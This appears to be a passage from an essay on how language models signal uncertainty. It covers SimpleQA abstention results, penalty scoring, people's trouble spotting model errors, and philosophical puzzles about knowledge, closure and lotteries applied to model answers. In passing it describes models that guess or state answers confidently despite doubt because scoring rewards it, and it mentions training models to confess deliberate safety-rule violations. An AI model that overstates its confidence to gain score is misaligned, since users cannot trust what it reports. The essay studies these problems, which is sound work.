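A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model when only right answers count, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones. The newer model declines to answer far more often, yet more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so it still often answered when it should have declined.

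Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. They examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and to subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

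c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's chance of being right, c, exceeds the target, t, so the model should answer only then. With a target of 90 per cent, it loses nine points for each mistake.

Which system scores best depends on the penalty for mistakes. If each "I know" counts as an answer and each silence as "I don't know", then under ordinary scoring the system that always claims to know gets 900 points, System A gets 855 and System B gets 720. With nine points off for each mistake, the order reverses. System B gets 675, System A gets 315, and the system that always claims to know gets zero.

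New scoring that penalizes wrong answers can reward a model for using whatever ability it has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and can give developers a reason to improve that ability, but it can't supply the ability itself. A model with no signal of its own errors could respond to the penalty only by answering everything or nothing.

### Whether users can make up the difference

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* suggests that people mostly can't spot a model's unflagged mistakes by reading its explanations. Participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Participants also tended to overrate the models' accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations.

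Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants could also give their own answer after reading the model's. They kept the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so an expert might do better, but someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar country is in much the same position as they were.

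DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that good internal calibration doesn't help if the model's wording doesn't reflect it. A model could be 70 per cent confident in answers that are right 70 per cent of the time and still state them all without expressing any doubt.

### The words "know" and "believe"

Saying "I know" makes a stronger claim than saying "I believe", since nobody can know a falsehood. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used 13,000 questions to test whether 15 language models handle this difference correctly. The models did not reliably apply the rule that whatever someone knows must be true. They also had trouble acknowledging that people hold false beliefs, especially when those people were the users. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time about other people's false beliefs, but only 54.4 per cent about false beliefs the user stated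 in the first person.

The version later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered 24 models. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the newest were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true claims from false ones, but still had difficulty with sentences that began "I believe that". A model may correct a false claim instead of answering the question about what the user believes.

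These results concern how models interpret other people's sentences, not how well they judge their own answers. A system could mark every right answer with a star, and no wrong ones, without understanding the word "know". But if a model doesn't reliably treat "know" as implying truth, a user can't assume that it chose "I know" over "I think" because it had stronger grounds. Only the model's record can show whether it is right more often when it says "I know".

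### Errors that the signal cannot detect

To know that it has made no mistake, a model needs support beyond the answer itself. An internal signal can provide some, because it often differs between right and wrong answers even when the model's words, such as "Okayama, and that's correct", are the same. If the model bases its claim to be correct on that signal, and would have withheld the claim had the signal been weak, the claim rests on more than an inference from the answer. A probe that only researchers can read gives this support to them, but not to the model unless the model's own replies depend on the same information.

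How useful the signal is depends on what causes the errors. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise naturally from learning from text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Because the model has little information about these birthdays, its answers tend to vary, as they did for Kalai's birthday, and a signal based on agreement has a good chance of exposing the errors.

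Errors in the training text are harder for a model to detect. Kalai and colleagues note that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. If all the texts about the Ikeda garden shared an error, model B would repeat it consistently, and nothing inside the model would distinguish it from a fact, because B would produce both in the same way.

Researchers have found mistakes that models make with high internal confidence, though bad text may not explain all of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* also describes an attempt to train models to confess, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for factual errors. The paper's explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. Probes for truthfulness also tend to work less well on kinds of questions they weren't trained on,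 so a good score on one subject is weak evidence of how well a probe will work on another.

System B could have this weakness despite its record. Suppose 95 of its 100 wrong answers are guesses and the other five repeat errors from its training text. If it stays silent after every guess and says "I know" after every copied error, it has the record in the table, with 99.3 per cent of its claims true. Its "I know" then rules out a wrong guess but not a copied error. On Schaffer's view, when System B says "I know" after a right answer, it knows that the answer is right rather than a wrong guess, but not that it is right rather than an error copied from a bad source.

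Whether the model knows *simply* that its answer is right then depends on which alternatives are relevant, which is disputed. It does know this if copied errors are rare enough to ignore, but if they are relevant, its good record with guesses doesn't help.

A model may still detect an error that appears in only part of its training text. If some pages put the garden in the wrong city while others describe the walk to it from Okayama Castle, the model's answers may vary with the wording of the question, and that inconsistency would be a warning. As more pages repeat the mistake, the warning weakens and the model's confidence rises.

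## What follows when a model gives many answers

When System B says "I know", it is right 99.3 per cent of the time. A user with one question can reasonably rely on that. But if a publisher collects 100 of these answers into a guidebook, there is only about an even chance that the book contains no mistakes, assuming the errors are independent. The chance that n independent answers are all right is pⁿ, where p is the chance that each one is right:

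| Chance that each answer is right | All of 10 right | All of 100 right | All of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

This is a problem for multi-premise closure, the principle that if you know several claims, and believe a conclusion because the claims together entail it, you know the conclusion. If a model knows each of 100 answers and infers that all of them are true, the principle implies that it knows this too. Single-premise closure avoids this particular problem because a conclusion can't be less probable than a premise that entails it, though it can easily be less probable than each of several premises that entail it only together.

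### When errors come together

A model's errors are often not independent, since many of its answers may come from the same texts. Suppose a model writes a guide with 100 claims, ten from each of ten articles, and each claim is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the claims from an article are either all right or all wrong, the chance of a guide without errors is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if all the claims were independent. However, a guide with any errors would have at least ten.

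Errors can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If every guide had exactly one wrong claim, in a random place, each claim would still be 99 per cent likely to be right, but no guide would be free of errors. All these cases average one error per guide, so the share of right answers alone can't show how often a whole guide is right. To find that out, the tester has to count the guides without errors.

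### The author who admits to mistakes

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains some, and he says so in the preface. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

A model that says each of its 100 answers is correct, but adds that some are wrong, is in the author's position. If the answers are independent and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, at least one is almost certainly wrong. If each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance of at least one mistake falls to 63 per cent, so the model should say only that there are probably some mistakes.

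Makinson tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the unwelcome implication that the author has to change some of his beliefs to make the set rational, but he didn't say which ones.

Nobody can know all 101 claims, because at least one is false. Multi-premise closure faces a harder case when the false claim is the preface. Suppose all 100 answers happen to be true, and the model knows each of them by ordinary standards. Does it also know that they are all true?

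### Denying multi-premise closure

On one view, a person can know each of many claims without knowing that they are all true, because small risks of error that are compatible with knowledge can add up to one that is too large. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, sets out what she considers the strongest argument for this view. People can know many independent things that each have a slight chance of being false. For example, she knows that if she drops her pen it will land on the table, although physics allows a minute chance that it will pass through. With enough such claims, at least one is probably false. Anyone who believes they are all true and turns out to be right is then right only by luck, and so doesn't know it.

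The drawback of rejecting the step from two known claims to their combination is that sentences like "I know that the Ikeda garden is in Okayama and I know that the Mito garden is in Tokyo, but I don't know that both are true" could be correct. Some very simple reasoning would also stop being a reliable way to gain knowledge. From p, anyone can infer "if q, then both p and q", and someone who also knows q can then infer "both p and q". So a person who rejects combining known claims but keeps single-premise closure must also reject the step from knowing "if q, then r" and q to knowing r.

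Lasonen-Aarnio argues that single-premise closure doesn't escape the problem either, because reasoning carries its own risks. Suppose someone starts from a mathematical truth and makes a long series of deductions, each from a single premise and each with a slight chance of a slip. They make no slips, but they were unlikely to get through the whole series without one. If luck of that kind rules out knowledge, they don't know the conclusion, even though every step was competent. She thinks the most obvious repair is to require that the combined risk from the premises and the reasoning be small enough. Knowing the premises would then not guarantee that one can gain knowledge by deducing things from them.

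### Denying that the model knows the single answers

A sceptic can keep multi-premise closure by saying that any risk of error rules out knowledge, and so the model didn't know any of the separate answers. Requiring a very high probability instead of certainty doesn't help, because a longer list brings the problem back. If each answer is 99.99 per cent likely to be right, 10,000 independent answers again have only a 37 per cent chance of all being right.

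Hardly anyone would know anything by the sceptic's standard. The review *Knowledge and Lotteries* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that if people should assert only what they know, and base decisions only on what they know, then by that standard nearly everything they say and decide is also improper.

### Knowing something improbable

The remaining option is to say that a model that knows each of its answers can also know that they are all true, however unlikely that was. Timothy Williamson defends this view in *Probability and Danger* (2009), arguing that safety depends on which situations are close to the actual one and not on how probable they are. If no answer on the list is false in any close situation, then "all the answers are true" isn't false in any close situation either. Adding more such answers lowers the probability that they are all true, but it doesn't make that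 claim unsafe. An improbable truth can therefore be safe, and even a very probable one is unsafe if it is false in some close situation.

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) explains why people are still inclined to say that the model doesn't know. He uses a mathematical model of a person with imperfect discrimination. In a numerical example, each answer has a position on a scale from 0 to 198. An answer is false at 0 and true everywhere else, and the person can't rule out any position within 99 steps of the actual one. They know the answer is true only if its position is above 99, since otherwise they can't rule out 0.

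Now suppose the actual position is 198. The person knows that the answer is true, but for all they know the position is anywhere from 99 to 198. They would know the answer at all of these 100 positions except position 99. If the positions are equally likely, the probability on their evidence that they know the answer is 99 per cent. With 100 independent answers, all at 198, they know every answer and therefore know that all are true. But the probability on their evidence that they know this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and with 1,000 answers it is less than one in 20,000.

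Williamson thinks we notice that such a person very probably doesn't know that all the answers are true, and wrongly conclude that they don't know it. He accepts that his mathematics assumes closure and so can't prove it. The mathematics shows only that we should expect apparent exceptions if closure is true.

This view requires us to accept that a model could know its 1,000 answers are all true even when a sensible person would bet heavily against it. It also gives the model no way to tell when it has this knowledge, because a model that knows all 1,000 answers may have the same test record and the same confidence as one that got ten wrong.

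### Why long odds are not enough

If knowledge required only truth and a high enough probability, people could know that their lottery tickets will lose. Most people would say they can't know this before the draw, however long the odds. But in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), Hawthorne observes that we claim to know many ordinary things that entail that a ticket will lose. In an example that Alspector-Kelly discusses, you know that you can't afford an African safari next week, and this entails that you won't win a big prize before then.

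The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a reason to deny that you know your lottery ticket will lose. If you knew, you could reason that the ticket is worthless and sell it for a cent, which would clearly be bad reasoning. Hill and Schechter, however, say in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief* that they are tempted to think someone can know that a given ticket out of ten million will lose, though they call Hawthorne's case against this strong.

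Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, argues that everyday life is full of similar cases. Someone who parks in a large city has in effect entered a lottery in which the "winners" lose their cars. He identifies three features that such cases share with lotteries. The theft of this car would be unlikely but not abnormal. The owner has some statistical reason to think it might be stolen. And it would be arbitrary to believe this car is safe without believing the same of every similar car, although some of them will be stolen.

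Vogel doesn't conclude that closure fails. He suggests that people first treat the chance of theft as zero, and so say that the owner knows where the car is. Once someone mentions theft, they give that chance more weight and may then withdraw both claims.

The philosopher John Pollock tried to distinguish the lottery paradox from the preface paradox. According to *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013), he argued that lottery tickets are negatively relevant to one another. This is true when exactly one ticket must win, since each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win. The statements in a book are not related in this way. But *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) cites work by Goodwin and Neufeld showing that the tickets in many state and provincial lotteries are independent, and they raise the same puzzle. Whether someone has any evidence about the particular ticket or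 statement seems to matter more.

### A model that knows only its error rate

Suppose a test has shown that model B answers 99 per cent of garden questions correctly. A user points to one claim in B's guide and asks whether it is one of the mistakes. B says it isn't, and its only reason is the test result. This case has all three of Vogel's features: a mistake here would not be abnormal, the test gives some reason to expect one, and B could say the same about every other claim in the guide. So B doesn't seem to know that this claim isn't a mistake, and a score of 99.99 per cent wouldn't change that.

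B may still know where the Ikeda garden is, because that answer rests on what B learned about the garden, not on its test score. The dispute about closure is again over whether B can know where the garden is without knowing that this answer isn't one of its mistakes.

Alspector-Kelly describes a test that the philosopher Martin Smith proposed for evidence about a particular case. Evidence supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. Winning a lottery needs no special explanation, so the odds alone can't justify believing that your ticket lost. But if you watch the draw on television, see that the numbers don't match your ticket, and have won anyway, something must have gone wrong, such as a misreading or a broadcast of the wrong draw. Watching the draw can therefore justify believing that your ticket lost, even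 if people misread numbers more often than they win lotteries.

By this test, a model that picks its words partly at random can be much like a lottery, since a wrong word may need no more explanation than an unlucky draw. A confidence score that is right 99.9 per cent of the time improves the odds, but someone who knows only that figure still knows only how likely the answer is to be right. A page about this garden on its official site is different, because an error there would need an explanation.

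Smith's view also preserves multi-premise closure for justified belief. It therefore implies that an author who is justified in believing every sentence of a book is justified in believing that the book has no errors, and is not justified in writing the modest preface. This is hard to accept when the author's last ten books all needed corrections.

Safety theorists explain the lottery differently. They say you don't know that your ticket will lose, because a slightly different movement of the balls would have made it win. They have to add that you also don't know that you can't afford the safari while you hold the ticket. On this view, whether a model knows an answer depends on how easily it could have been wrong about that question, not on its overall error rate.

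Alspector-Kelly objects that safety can depend on facts that nobody involved has noticed. Suppose a ball you need is stuck in the lottery machine, so your ticket could not easily win. If you haven't noticed, you still don't seem to know that it will lose. Similarly, even if the model never gets cities wrong, a user who has seen only the 99 per cent figure doesn't seem to know that its answer about a city is right. To know that, the user would have to learn where the mistakes occur.

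The sceptic says people know neither the lottery claims nor the ordinary claims that entail them. This view is consistent, but it means we can't use "know" to distinguish an answer someone has looked up from one nobody has checked.

### A long report and a long argument

A model that writes a guide with 100 claims can list the support for each one. One claim might come from a garden's website, another from training, and a third from an inference based on the other two. This information helps a reader decide which claims to check, unlike a label of "99 per cent" beside every claim.

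The model can say that about one claim in 100 across the whole guide is likely to be wrong, an estimate that holds whether or not the errors are independent. The model should also say which claims share a source, since those may all be wrong together. Someone who denies multi-premise closure can let the model add that it knows particular claims, but not that it knows the whole guide is right. Williamson can allow that the model might know even this, though it would seldom be in a position to say so. A sceptic would not let the model use "know" at all, but could still accept everything else it says.

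How much the accumulated risk matters depends on what the reader needs. A traveller whose plan relies on three of the claims can be at least 97 per cent sure that all three are right, whether or not the errors are independent. If errors are independent, a publisher who wants a 95 per cent chance of an error-free guide needs each claim to be about 99.95 per cent likely to be right. Checking half the claims and correcting any mistakes would raise the chance of an error-free guide only from 37 to 61 per cent.

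A mistake does more damage in a chain of reasoning than in a list of separate claims. If one of 100 claims in a guide is wrong, the other 99 are unaffected, but a mistake at step 10 of a 100-step argument can remove the support for everything after it. The conclusion may still be true, but the model would then be right by luck. So even when high confidence that each step follows from the one before is justified, confidence in the conclusion may have to be much lower. In mathematics, a proof checker can remove most of the risk of a faulty step.

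A user can sometimes check a conclusion without going back over the steps. If a model takes 100 uncertain steps to find two factors of a large number, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them on a calculator, however many of the steps were wrong.
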